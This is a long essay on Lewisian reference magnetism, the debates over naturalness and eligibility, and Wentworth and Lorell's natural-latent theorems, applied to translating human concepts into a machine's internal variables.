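Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis also held that naturalness directly constrains what words refer to. Schwarz's *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006) names Theodore Sider, Brian Weatherson and Robert Stalnaker among those who credit Lewis with this view. Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* treats the two papers as Lewis's most detailed answer to how anything comes to be about anything. Schwarz thinks the two papers contain a view Lewis did not hold. He argued this at length in *Against Magnetism* (2014) and then defended it against a reply by Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride.

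Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that Lewis held this view. First, it has obvious faults, such as failing to explain how logical words like "and" get their meaning, and Lewis mentioned that fault as though it were Putnam's problem rather than his own. Second, it conflicts with Lewis's account of language because it gives conventions no role. Third, Lewis presented it with caveats. Schwarz believes that Lewis was offering the best reply available to someone who accepts Putnam's assumptions, partly because Lewis believed that a similar problem about thought had a similar solution. According to Schwarz, Janssen-Lauret and MacBride respond that Lewis meant what he wrote, and that the theory completes his earlier work, which had explained the truth conditions of sentences but not the reference of words.

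The letters they cite are consistent with either reading. In one from 1988, Lewis hopes that fit will settle the matter once naturalness has removed the "gruesome" interpretations, but he doubts how far one can go while ignoring the difference between thought and language. Schwarz points to the strongest evidence against his own reading, a footnote in a 1993 paper. Lewis writes there that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought", and that the more eligible candidate wins by default. Schwarz admits that he had earlier misdescribed this footnote as only about thought.

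Williams's position falls between the two sides. He agrees that the theory in *Putnam's Paradox* is a simplified stand-in and that conventions pair whole sentences with truth conditions. But many assignments of referents to words yield the same truth conditions, and in 1975 Lewis had written that the right one is the best by our usual standards. Williams connects this with the later work on laws. If simplicity means shortness in a language of perfectly natural predicates, the simplest assignment is also the most eligible, and no extra principle about reference is needed. Schwarz finds this view coherent but sees no reason to think Lewis held it. He also sees no reason to care whether words have natural referents, since any referents that yield the right truth conditions would do. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, also regard the balance of fit and eligibility as a toy theory and think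 naturalness matters mainly in Lewis's account of thought. So Lewis probably did not believe the simple theory in full. Given the footnote, it is harder to settle whether he thought naturalness helps determine what words refer to at all.

Where naturalness enters Lewis's theory matters for translating human concepts into a machine's variables. On the simple view, a developer could judge a translation word by word, weighing how natural a property it assigns to "diamond" against how many human answers it makes true. On Williams's reading, naturalness chooses only among translations that give every sentence the same truth conditions. The vault's owner hardly needs that choice, because a translation that shifts referents consistently never gives her a wrong answer. The direct translator and the human simulator do assign different truth conditions to "the diamond is in the vault", so the choice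 between them would have to rest on conventions, which depend on what the owner and other speakers believe and intend. If Schwarz is right, naturalness can help only by ruling out odd interpretations of those beliefs and intentions, before anyone looks at the machine.

### Everyday kinds are a long way from physics

Definition length may rank ordinary things badly or not at all. Williams admits he has no idea how to define "shoe" or "string" in the vocabulary of microphysics. If no such definition exists, the measure gives shoes no degree of naturalness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sider raised a related worry in 1995. Green and grue may both have only infinitely long definitions, in which case the measure cannot produce the ranking Lewis most needed, with green above grue.

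Very long finite definitions can also make the wrong meaning win. To continue with invented numbers, suppose that "cat" needs 1,000,000 connectives and "contains carbon" needs 100, and that 30 percent of what people accept about cats would still be true if "cat" meant "contains carbon". At a penalty of 0.001 per connective, the ordinary meaning scores 1 − 1,000 = −999 and the carbon meaning scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so "cat" would mean "contains carbon". The penalty has to be below about 0.0000007 to avoid this. At 0.0000005, the ordinary meaning scores 0.5 and the carbon meaning scores just under 0.3, so "cat" keeps its ordinary meaning.

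But green's score is now only 0.000042 higher than grue's, while one false sentence in a thousand lowers a score by 0.001. Suppose speakers guess that a buried stone is green, when it is blue and nobody will examine it before 2100. Their guess is false if "green" means green and true if it means grue. That one mistake would be enough to make "green" mean grue. No single penalty gives the right result for both "cat" and "green" in this example.

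Interpretations on which people are always talking about numbers may also be a problem. Schwarz doubts that these must use especially unnatural referents. If the sets of numbers they use have shorter definitions than cats and shoes do, definition length favors such an interpretation. Williams (2007) still considers eligibility the best reply to arguments like Putnam's for someone who takes Lewis's general approach, though Williams (2005), an earlier draft of the paper, argues that eligibility has severe limitations.

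### Three ways to repair the measure

One of the three repairs Williams discusses is to find perfectly natural properties at larger scales, an approach he calls macronaturalism. Geology, biology and ecology also have lawlike regularities, real similarities and causes, so perhaps some of their properties are perfectly natural too. The definition of "cat" could then start from biology and would be much shorter, but "shoe", "cruelty" and most everyday verbs would still need definitions. If biology counts, it is also hard to see why psychology or even semantics should not. A theory that treats reference itself as a basic natural relation no longer explains reference. Macronaturalism also conflicts with the idea that perfectly natural properties can vary independently of one another, because it seems impossible for two animals to be exact physical duplicates and yet differ biologically. Williams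 objects that this approach changes the whole picture of what is fundamental to account for language, which is one small part of the world.

Another repair, comparative naturalism, drops definitions and treats "more natural than" as basic. Green is then more natural than grue, and biological kinds are more natural than artifacts, with no calculation behind either judgment. The trouble comes when someone has to rank whole interpretations. Suppose a language has the words "rock", "tree" and "human", and interpretations A, B and C assign them different referents, with the following order of naturalness:

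| Word | Most natural referent | Next | Least natural referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rock" | A | B | C |
| "Tree" | B | C | A |
| "Human" | C | A | B |

If interpretation A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, then no interpretation comes out best. Measuring eligibility by length of definition would avoid this problem because lengths can be added up, but a bare ordering gives no numbers to add. Williams notes that Hansen and Morreau have since argued that a version of Arrow's theorem applies here. Arrow proved that no method of combining several rankings into one can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions at once.

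The remaining repair, parochial eligibility, measures definitions from the interpreter's own language. If the interpreter speaks English, then "shoe" and "cat" have the shortest possible definitions, and physics doesn't come into it. Williams lists several problems:

- English contains the word "refers", so an account of reference that starts from English is circular.
- If the French use "vert" for a slightly bluer range of shades than English speakers use "green" for, the theory would pull "vert" toward the English boundary.
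- English speakers can use "that" to pick out almost any property, including a shifted one, which would make everything equally eligible.
- Beings in a very different world could surely refer to things around them for which English has no words.

Williams thinks a better version could survive. It could start from the vocabulary of completed physics, chemistry and biology. Or it could start from an edited English, which drops confused words and the words for reference and meaning, and adds a word for every property close to one that English marks arbitrarily. He accepts that the starting point would still be partly conventional. For example, whether "spork" is a highly eligible word would depend on whether the theorist uses the English of 1900 or of 2000.

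This last repair is hard to use for translating human concepts into a machine's variables. If eligibility starts from the owner's English, she must already know which functions of the machine's variables her words pick out, which is what she wanted to learn. If it starts from the machine's own variables, she can measure it, but she would be favoring whatever the machine happens to represent compactly. A compact variable for what the camera shows would then be as eligible as a compact variable for the diamond.

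### One word for many roles

Lewis also used naturalness to explain things that have nothing to do with language. Dorr and Hawthorne do not try to decide whether naturalness is real. They list what Lewis claimed about it and ask how much of the list a single ranking of properties could satisfy. These are some of the entries:

- Everything about the world depends on which things have which perfectly natural properties.
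- The perfectly natural properties are independent of one another.
- Two things are exact duplicates if their parts match in all perfectly natural properties.
- The laws of nature follow from something that one can express simply in terms of perfectly natural properties.
- The more natural a property is, the more similar the things that share it are.
- A more natural property has a simpler definition and, other things equal, is easier to refer to.

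Some of these conflict. If a property's naturalness depends on how different a thing that has it must be from a thing that lacks it, then a property and its negation are always equally natural, and a conjunction is always at least as natural as its least natural part. If naturalness depends on definition length, a long conjunction is less natural than its parts. If it depends on how similar the things that share a property must be, "negatively charged and grue" is at least as natural as "negatively charged", and the most natural properties describe a thing in every detail.

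The first two entries also do not determine which properties are perfectly natural. Dorr and Hawthorne prove that if one set of properties satisfies strong versions of both, many other sets do too, including the set of all their negations. Another such set can be built from any claim about how many things the universe contains. Each original property is replaced by a new one, so that "is negatively charged", for example, becomes "is negatively charged if and only if that claim is true". The new properties look a lot like grue, but the first two entries alone give no reason to prefer the originals. This affects the measure of eligibility, because the length of a definition depends on the properties it starts from.

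They also point out that "similar" is vague and its meaning varies with context, so the link between naturalness and similarity may not give a definite ranking. Anyone who wants to choose the most natural translation therefore has to decide which of these roles provides the ranking. If they choose similarity, or simplicity in the language of physics, they still need to argue that words tend to refer to whatever ranks highest by that measure.

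## Whether naturalness breaks ties or overrides what speakers mean

Even if philosophers agreed on which properties are natural, Lewis's theory would still need a rule for weighing naturalness against what speakers accept. Naturalness might only break ties between interpretations that fit equally well, or it might give a word a referent that its speakers would reject. Chalmers distinguishes these possibilities and doubts that naturalness has as much power as Lewis's theory gives it.

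### Working through speakers' beliefs or around them

Chalmers calls a constraint on reference theory-internal if it works through what speakers accept or are disposed to judge. For example, if people assume that gold is a single natural substance, a collection of different substances fits their beliefs badly, so naturalness affects reference through those beliefs. An answer to Putnam needs a theory-external constraint, which doesn't work through what speakers accept or are disposed to judge.

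Strong reference magnetism, the view Chalmers finds in Lewis, makes naturalness the only constraint on reference that comes from outside the theory. Weak reference magnetism gives naturalness a role only within the theory, where speakers associate "electron" with a description such as "the relatively natural thing that plays such-and-such a role in physics".

Chalmers argues for the weak view by using Lewis's own reasoning against him. Lewis treated causal links as part of what speakers accept because the links matter for some words and not others, and speakers' judgments about cases show when they do. Chalmers thinks the same is true of naturalness. "Mass" seems to need a natural referent, "weight" less so (otherwise it would presumably refer to mass), and "Canberra" hardly at all. These differences match how natural speakers expect each referent to be. People who learn the chemistry also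 judge, without needing a theory of reference, that "gold" refers to the element and not to the element together with fool's gold.

This leads him to distinguish two kinds of fit. Thick fit includes any preference for natural things in speakers' views, and thin fit leaves it out. Chalmers agrees that naturalness can defeat thin fit, as it does with "gold". Ultra-strong reference magnetism is the view that naturalness can defeat thick fit as well, so that speakers who know all the relevant facts and think carefully could still be wrong about what their word refers to.

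### The borders of Europe

Chalmers discusses an extreme case from the philosopher John Hawthorne. Europe has a very convoluted border, and a rectangle on the map is much simpler. If naturalness can override speakers' judgments, "Europe" might refer to the rectangle, and most of what people believe about Europe's borders would be false.

Some invented numbers show when this would happen. Suppose people have judged 100 places to be inside or outside Europe. The real border fits all 100 judgments and has a definition of length 60. A rectangle fits 95 and has a definition of length 4. As with "green" and "grue", a candidate's score is its fit minus its length times a weight, but fit is now the number of judgments it gets right. At a weight of 0.1, the real border scores 100 − 6 = 94 and the rectangle scores 95 − 0.4 = 94.6, so "Europe" refers to the rectangle. At a weight of 0.05, the real border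 wins by 97 to 94.8. The rectangle wins at any weight above 5/56, or about 0.089.

The judgments and definitions don't determine whether the weight is above or below 0.089, so the theory has to specify the weight. It also has to specify whether fit is the number of judgments a definition matches or the proportion. If people judge 1,000 places and the rectangle fits 950, then at a weight of 0.1 per unit the real border wins by 994 to 949.6, although the rectangle fits the same proportion of judgments as before. Anyone who picks a low weight because it makes the real border win is relying on speakers' judgments to set the weight.

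As with "cat" and "green", no single weight gives the right answer in every case. Suppose people called 100 nuggets "gold" and five of them were fool's gold. "Gold or fool's gold" fits all 100 judgments and the element fits 95. If the definitions had lengths 60 and 4 respectively, the scores would be the same as for Europe. A weight of 0.1 would then give the right answer for gold and the wrong one for Europe, and a weight of 0.05 would do the reverse.

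The two cases differ in what people would say if they knew more. After a chemical test they would take back the five judgments about fool's gold, but after studying a map they would keep their judgments about Europe. If we count only informed judgments, the element fits all 100 and its rival fits 95, while the real border still fits all 100 and the rectangle fits 95. We then get the right answer in both cases even if we give naturalness zero weight.

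This supports Chalmers's main objection to the ultra-strong view. The evidence for magnetism comes from speakers' judgments that words like "gold" and "mass" refer to fairly simple things, so it gives no support to a theory on which such judgments are often wrong. A defender could claim that people who learned the correct theory of reference would judge Europe to be rectangular. Chalmers finds it almost as unattractive to hold that everyone except a few philosophers is badly wrong about Europe's shape. He also asks whether naturalness could overrule a definition, such as that vixens are female foxes, or a stipulation that "glubs" are octagonal tables. If it could, the view is even stranger, and if not, naturalness fixes the reference of some words while descriptions fix the reference of others.

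### Breaking ties and nothing else

Weak magnetism avoids these problems, but it cannot answer Putnam alone, because a shifted interpretation can reinterpret "natural" along with everything else. Chalmers therefore considers a position between the two, which he sums up as "no trumping, just tie-breaking". Considered judgments always win, but they leave many interpretations tied, and naturalness picks one. (Schwarz uses "weak magnetism" for a view like this, so the label means different things to the two philosophers.)

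Chalmers finds it suspicious that the external role of naturalness matches its internal role so neatly. If speakers already associate their words with descriptions of the form "the natural thing that does such-and-such", then only the word "natural" needs something outside those descriptions to fix its reference. Once it refers to naturalness, the descriptions determine what the other words refer to. Naturalness would have to be so natural that "natural" refers to it without any help from speakers. Chalmers calls this picture pleasing but odd, and takes it as a reason to look for a different account.

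He adds that naturalness could not be the only external constraint, because something must associate each word with its description. The obvious candidate is the word's inferential role, meaning the pattern of inferences in which people use it. His own sketch starts with a small set of basic concepts. Some, such as concepts of experiences, might get their content from consciousness, while logical and mathematical concepts might get theirs from their inferential roles. He admits that he does not have the details.

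Naturalness may have a small external role in this sketch. Someone who adds badly might be disposed to accept "65 + 78 = 5", but their plus sign still stands for addition. That may be because they *should* have answered 143, or because addition is so much more natural than the alternatives. Chalmers calls the second option intermediate magnetism. On this view, naturalness can correct irrational judgments and fill gaps where people have no disposition to judge, but it never overrides a judgment that is both informed and reflective.

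### Warren's argument that the pull does not exist

The philosopher Jared Warren accepts for the sake of argument that some properties are more natural than others. He argues that the supposed force of magnetism is arbitrarily weak, and that the best explanation is that no such force exists.

The Europe example suggests how the force of naturalness could shrink. Suppose one boundary has a definition of length 10,004, and a rival has a definition of length 4 but gets one place in 100 wrong. If people stand by all 100 judgments after learning the facts, the weight has to be below 0.0001. A more intricate boundary would need a lower weight still. If there is no limit to how complicated a boundary people can insist on, every positive weight is too high for some possible word.

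A defender can answer that even a very weak force breaks ties. If two candidates fit equally well, any positive weight on naturalness, however small, selects the more natural one, whereas a weight of zero selects neither. Putnam's shifted interpretations are exact ties, so the case for magnetism that rests on them doesn't need a strong force. The defender can even drop the weight and rank candidates by fit first, using naturalness only where fit is equal.

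Ranking fit above naturalness is safe only if fit means fit with speakers' considered judgments. If it means fit with whatever people happen to say, a single false guess about a buried stone could again make "green" mean grue. Warren can still ask why we should posit reference magnetism if any difference in considered use overrides it. The disagreement is over whether anything other than naturalness, such as Chalmers's inferential roles, can break the ties.

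### Why naturalness should matter

Even if naturalness does break ties, we can ask why it does so rather than some other feature of the candidates. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, invents the word "shmatural" for properties that stand to the natural ones as grue stands to green, and "shmeference" for a relation that favors them. Lewis cannot explain what is special about reference by replying that it simply is the relation that favors natural properties, because shmeference is just as much the relation that favors shmatural ones.

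The question is part of a broader challenge by the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta. Realists about naturalness hold that describing the world in natural terms is better, even when another description is equally true, and that this is not just a fact about human tastes. In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, Dasgupta calls the difficulty of explaining this the problem of missing value. *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (Andrews 2023) shows why realists can't solve it by answering that natural properties match the world's natural structure. Someone else could posit a "gratural" structure, made of properties like grue, and give the same reason for caring about that. Dasgupta finds none of the available explanations adequate, and suggests a return to Goodman's view that people project their categories onto a world that has none of its own.

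Sider first considers a quick reply, similar to one by Jonathan Schaffer. The question was what scientists *should* aim for, so anyone who brings up what they "shmould" aim for has changed the subject. Sider thinks this reply is premature. People who became more certain that the next raven would not be black each time they saw a black one could insist that reasoning this way is what "reasonable" means in their language. If we have nothing better to say for our own standard, it looks like an arbitrary choice of meaning.

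Sider concludes that a claim fails to be objective only if it would have a different truth value under another meaning that is as natural as the actual one and could do the same job in the language. Some bars serve an "appletini" and call it a martini. Even if English usage settles that it is one, people could easily have given "martini" a stricter and equally natural meaning, so whether an appletini is a martini is not an objective matter. Now suppose Mars contains exactly one atom of lithium, and define "lithium-minus" as lithium except for that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but the claim is as objective as any in chemistry because lithium-minus is far less natural than lithium.

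This is his answer to Dasgupta. He assumes that the correct account of what scientists ought to aim for mentions natural properties. The shifted "ought" replaces these properties with unnatural ones, so it is a much less natural relation and does not threaten the objectivity of the claim that scientists ought to look for laws. The same reply would apply to shmeference.

Sider's answer relies on naturalness at the decisive step, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that naturalness matters. He accepts this because he aims to give realists a reasonable way to resist the argument. Andrews objects that this leads to a stalemate, and proposes that the value of natural properties is basic and has no explanation. He adds that opponents who think properties matter because people prefer them should likewise explain why preferences matter. This shows that Dasgupta's demand is hard for everyone to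 meet, but not that natural properties have the value realists claim.

More recently, in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, Dasgupta (2025) questions objectivity itself. Whether a soccer player is offside depends only on where the players are, just as whether electrons have negative charge depends only on electrons, but people invented the offside rule. Dasgupta argues that a full account of objectivity must include basic facts about what we ought to do or think, and he doesn't believe there are any. If he is right, Sider's appeal to objectivity depends on the kind of unexplained value that Sider was asked to explain.

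Translation requires weaker assumptions about naturalness than realism does. Dasgupta allows explanations that appeal to human interests, and the owner of a vault wants a translation that stays correct in new cases. She can prefer natural properties if they serve that purpose, whether or not they have objective value. But then her tie-breaker depends on her purposes as well as on the structure of the world.

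### How anyone could know which properties are natural

Critics of magnetism ask how people could have found out which properties the world makes natural, well enough to know that exactly one of them lies near their use of a word. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, lists "Natural" among the words that metaphysicians treat like magic names, as though naming the solution were enough. He argues that if a constraint on reference makes a difference to what people could observe, it is just more theory, which a shifted interpretation can make true. If it makes no such difference, no evidence can show that it holds, and people cannot rule out that their words have no definite meaning.

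Warren (2017), in *Epistemology versus non-causal realism*, defends a more general argument that non-causal realism about any subject cannot reasonably explain how people know about that subject. It is not obvious that the argument applies to naturalness, because natural properties such as mass have effects. But the fact that mass is natural, while some gruesome variant of it is not, seems to have no effects of its own.

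One reply is that everyone already relies on some such knowledge. People who expect emeralds to stay green rather than grue treat some properties as better suited to prediction than others. If the same properties attract reference, magnetism adds no new mystery. A critic can answer that giving some theories a higher starting probability commits us to much less than reference magnets do. The reply also needs one ranking of properties to serve both induction and reference, and Dorr and Hawthorne's work gives reason to doubt that one ranking can fill all the roles Lewis had in mind.

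In *Accept No Substitutes*, Sider (2025) accepts that people might never find the natural properties. His critics imagine that physicists reason perfectly and settle on fractional charge as a basic property of matter, although it is not perfectly natural. Sider thinks any scientific realist should agree that the best methods can mislead. He adds that if fractional charge has a simple definition in natural terms, the physicists have found the laws after all, but if its definition would be hopelessly complicated, "fractional charge" probably refers to nothing, like "phlogiston".

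People can refer to things despite this kind of ignorance, as when someone who knows no chemistry refers to gold. But a developer who uses naturalness to choose a translation has to know, at least roughly, which candidate is more natural.

### Words like "some", "or" and "not"

The dispute so far concerns names and predicates. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud asks what happens if only the meanings of predicates can be more or less natural, and proves two results in the style of Putnam. In Sud's formal language, "some" maps a property to a proposition, which is a set of possible worlds. For example, it maps the property of being a diamond to the proposition that there is a diamond.

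One result assumes that there is a proposition the language cannot express, even with variables that stand for any possible object. This is plausible, because a language without "know" and related words cannot express that someone knows grass is green, and our language may have similar gaps compared with some richer language. No predicate of the language expresses the property that everything has in exactly the worlds where the inexpressible proposition is true. We can therefore reinterpret "some" to give the proposition that monkeys fly when applied to this property, and to behave normally otherwise, without changing the truth conditions of any sentence. The strange interpretation fits as well as the ordinary one, and its predicates are just as natural because all names and predicates keep their ordinary meanings.

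Sud's other result affects predicates too. It assumes that there is a perfectly natural "alien" property that no actual object has in any possible world, and that for any merely possible object, the proposition that it has this property is either impossible or inexpressible. Sud reinterprets a predicate that could never apply to anything, such as "non-self-identical", to stand for the alien property. Sud then adjusts the meanings of "some", "or" and "not" so that sentences are evaluated as if nothing could have that property, and proves that every sentence again keeps its truth conditions. The predicate's new meaning is at least as natural as its old one, so a preference for natural predicates can't rule it out.

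Naturalness favors the ordinary interpretation if logical words, like predicates, can have more and less natural meanings, because the adjusted meanings are so contrived. Sud does not prove that they can, and concludes only that anyone who accepts natural predicates because of Putnam's argument has the same reason to accept natural logical meanings. Someone might reply that the meaning of a logical word is just the set of inferences it allows, and that the strange "some" allows the same inferences as the ordinary one. This may answer the result about "some" alone, but not the cases where a predicate's meaning has changed as well.

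### What each view means for a translation

Sud's interpretations, like Putnam's shifted ones, would not harm the vault's owner. She has more reason to care whether a criterion can change an answer.

If naturalness only breaks ties, it never contradicts people's considered judgments. A developer would keep every translation that agrees with those judgments and then choose the most natural. If naturalness can override judgments, she may choose a translation that people would reject even after learning all the facts. This would let her correct mistaken labels, but a weight on naturalness that excluded the five pieces of fool's gold before anyone tested them would also redraw Europe as a rectangle. Restrictions on maps into neural networks can likewise break ties or override judgments. A developer who finds all the maps that match the labels and then takes the simplest is breaking a tie. If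 she allows only linear maps from the start, she may have to accept one that gets some labels wrong.

In practice, she has only people's actual answers, not the ones they would give if they knew more. Two translations can therefore agree with every label even though people's considered judgments would favor one of them. On Chalmers's view, that translation is correct whether or not it is the more natural one. Naturalness could still help her guess which one it is if people who learn more usually settle on the more natural candidate, as they do with gold. She could test this claim about human judgment in cases where people can learn the facts.

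## Natural latents and the proof that they translate

Lewis expected physics to discover the natural properties, but ranking everyday concepts like chair and cat by naturalness would take much more work. Researchers working on the natural abstraction hypothesis start closer to everyday concepts. They look for quantities that summarize one part of the world well enough to predict other parts. They define these quantities with probabilities, so they don't have to define a cat in terms of quarks. John Wentworth developed most of the theory, and he and David Lorell have proved that one class of these quantities translates into any rival model that meets a few conditions.

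### The separate claims in the hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than a full description contains the information that matters far away. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds and learning machines come to use about the same summaries.

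Any one of these could fail without the others. A world could be easy to summarize and still contain learners that all use different summaries, or learners that agree with one another but not with people.

Wentworth believes in abstractability partly because of chaos. If balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can predict where a particular ball is, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Only those few numbers are therefore useful for predicting the distant future of the box.

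He regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. He planned to simulate a physical system in detail, calculate which information about one part matters far away, and check whether there is little of it and whether people recognize it. Convergence seemed more mathematical to him because he hoped to prove which learners acquire which summaries, though he was not yet sure what the theorems should be.

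In their analysis of this research, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated two ideas that people sometimes confuse. The Universality Hypothesis is roughly Wentworth's claim of convergence. They explain why one might expect convergence using the example of a mouse running from a cat. The cat's position and direction affect the mouse in ways it could predict, while the movements of the cat's individual hairs do not, and this would be true for many goals other than escape. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that the shared abstractions are functions of information that one can recover from many different parts of a system. For example, one can work out how fast a gear is spinning from any small patch of it, but cannot work out the velocity of one particular atom from a distant patch.

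Universality includes the claim that the shared abstractions are roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's speed and temperature, or a single number that multiplies a power of the speed by a power of the temperature. There are infinitely many such numbers, and each preserves slightly different information. If the shared abstractions are discrete, most learners use speed and temperature and ignore the mixtures. Universality also includes the claim that a general learner can acquire any shared abstraction when it needs it, as a person who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that general learners may still differ in how much detail they can handle.

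### Two agents and two conditions

Natural latents are a later, more exact version of the idea of redundant information. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models assign the same probability to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements at two places or times. But Alice's model uses a latent A and Bob's uses a latent B.

Alice wants A to be a function of B. She can't look inside Bob's model, so she needs a condition on her own latent that works whatever latent Bob uses. The only restriction on Bob, besides the shared predictions, is that his latent, like Alice's, must fully explain the connection between the two observations.

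This restriction is mediation. A latent L mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | l) = P(x₁ | l) × P(x₂ | l)

The other condition is redundancy. A latent L is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if each one alone is enough to work it out. That is, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that, with probability 1,

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In terms of entropy, redundancy means H(L | X₁) = H(L | X₂) = 0. If the observations are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the color of the bicycle is redundant to the extent that any one patch reveals it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

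Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, we can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two separate chunks that each contain a great many molecules, so temperature is very nearly redundant. Chaos has scrambled everything else, so once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk give us practically no information about the motions in the other.

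It matters how we group the observations. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates. But one roll reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is not redundant over single rolls. It is nearly redundant over two batches of 500 rolls, because both give about the same estimate. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this in any case, because their error bounds get worse as the number of observations grows.

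### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of M. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but a short calculation is enough when both conditions hold exactly and R has finitely many possible values.

Fix a value m of the mediator M. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal R, so they always agree. Suppose that, given m, R is "yes" with probability 0.7. By independence, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are both "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But since they always agree, that probability must be 0.7, which is a contradiction. In general, the probability *p* of any value of R given m must satisfy *p* = *p*², so *p* is 0 or 1. So m determines R, which means R is a function of M.

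Suppose Alice's latent A is natural. Because it is redundant, A equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), which always agree. Their agreement depends only on the probabilities of the observations, and Bob assigns the same probabilities, so the two functions always agree in his model too. Since his latent B mediates, the theorem implies that A is a function of B. This holds for every latent Bob is allowed to use, including ones Alice has never thought of.

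Conversely, because a natural latent mediates, it determines every other latent that is redundant over the same observations. It is therefore both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant quantity. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates this with two batches of 1,000 die rolls. The die's bias is the smallest summary of everything in one batch that bears on the other, and also the most that anyone can calculate from each batch separately.

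Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect convergence. A system that must predict some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to pass along the smallest mediator, and one that must work when some of its inputs are unreliable should tend to track information present in every input. They offer these as intuitions and do not prove that any particular learner behaves this way.

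They also apply the result to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain everything connecting them. If the old theory's concepts are natural latents over those two parts, those concepts are functions of the new theory's latents. A scientist could in principle check whether the old concepts are natural latents before anyone had invented the new theory. Their example is Newtonian gravity, which had to carry over to general relativity in the appropriate limit.

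### Why no other latent gives the guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂. It is therefore redundant, and since it mediates, it is natural.

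The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is essential. Without it, she could always get her guarantee by using a constant, which is a function of every variable but contains no information.

A small example shows how the conditions sort good latents from bad ones. Let S, N₁ and N₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₁ be the pair (S, N₁) and X₂ the pair (S, N₂). The observations share S, and each also has its own bit of noise. The table lists five latents an agent might use, where C is a fair coin toss independent of the observations.

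| Latent | Bits X₁ and X₂ still share once we know the latent | Bits of uncertainty about it given X₁ | Bits of uncertainty about it given X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁, which is (S, N₁) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (S, N₁, N₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (S, C) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only S has zeros in every column, so it is the natural latent. Every other latent with a zero in the first of these columns contains S, as the theorem requires. If Alice uses S, she can translate it into any of these models. If she uses X₁ and Bob uses X₂, they can translate only S, the part that X₁ and X₂ have in common.

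Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observations are independent once we know this common value. In the table's example, the first bit of X₁ always equals the first bit of X₂, and the observations are independent given that bit.

Two fair bits that agree 90 percent of the time have no exact natural latent. Both are 0 with probability 0.45, both are 1 with probability 0.45, and each of the two ways of disagreeing has probability 0.05. All four combinations can happen, so if f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), then f₁(0) and f₁(1) must each equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1). The common value is therefore a constant, which can't mediate between the bits because they are correlated.

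Alice can still use X₁ as her latent and Bob can use X₂. Their predictions are identical, and both latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. But knowing X₂ only reduces Bob's uncertainty about X₁ from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. A third agent might suppose there is a hidden bit Z, and that each observation is a copy of Z that is wrong 5.3 percent of the time. This agent makes the same predictions too, and knowing Z leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about either Alice's latent or Bob's. No evidence from X₁ and X₂ could settle which of the three is right.

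The disagreement shrinks as the observations become more alike. If the bits agree 99.9 percent of the time, knowing one of X₁ and X₂ leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other. Alfred Harwood, who has worked on natural latents with Jeremy Gillen, points out a general bound. If a latent is a function of two observations X and Y, its uncertainty is at most H(Y | X) given X and at most H(X | Y) given Y. So when two observations nearly determine each other, any function of them is nearly redundant.

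### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real examples such as the gas satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version with errors. The mediation error of M, ε_med, is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know M. The redundancy errors of R, ε₁ and ε₂, are the bits of uncertainty about R that remain given X₁ alone and given X₂ alone. The theorem is then

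H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

The proof needs one more quantity, I(R; X₁ | M), which is the number of bits by which learning X₁ reduces our uncertainty about R when we already know M. Our uncertainty about R given M is I(R; X₁ | M) plus the uncertainty that would remain if we also learned X₁, which is at most ε₁. I(R; X₁ | M) is at most the information that X₁ shares with R and X₂ together, given M. Given M, X₁ shares at most ε_med bits with X₂, and once we also know X₂, at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R are left for X₁ to remove. Adding ε₁, ε_med and ε₂ gives the bound. When all three errors are zero, the bound reduces to the exact theorem.

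No tighter bound holds in general, because the two correlated bits reach this one. If Alice's latent is X₁, her mediation error is zero, X₁ determines her latent exactly, and X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The bound is then 0.47 bits, which is exactly the uncertainty that Bob's latent leaves about hers if his is X₂.

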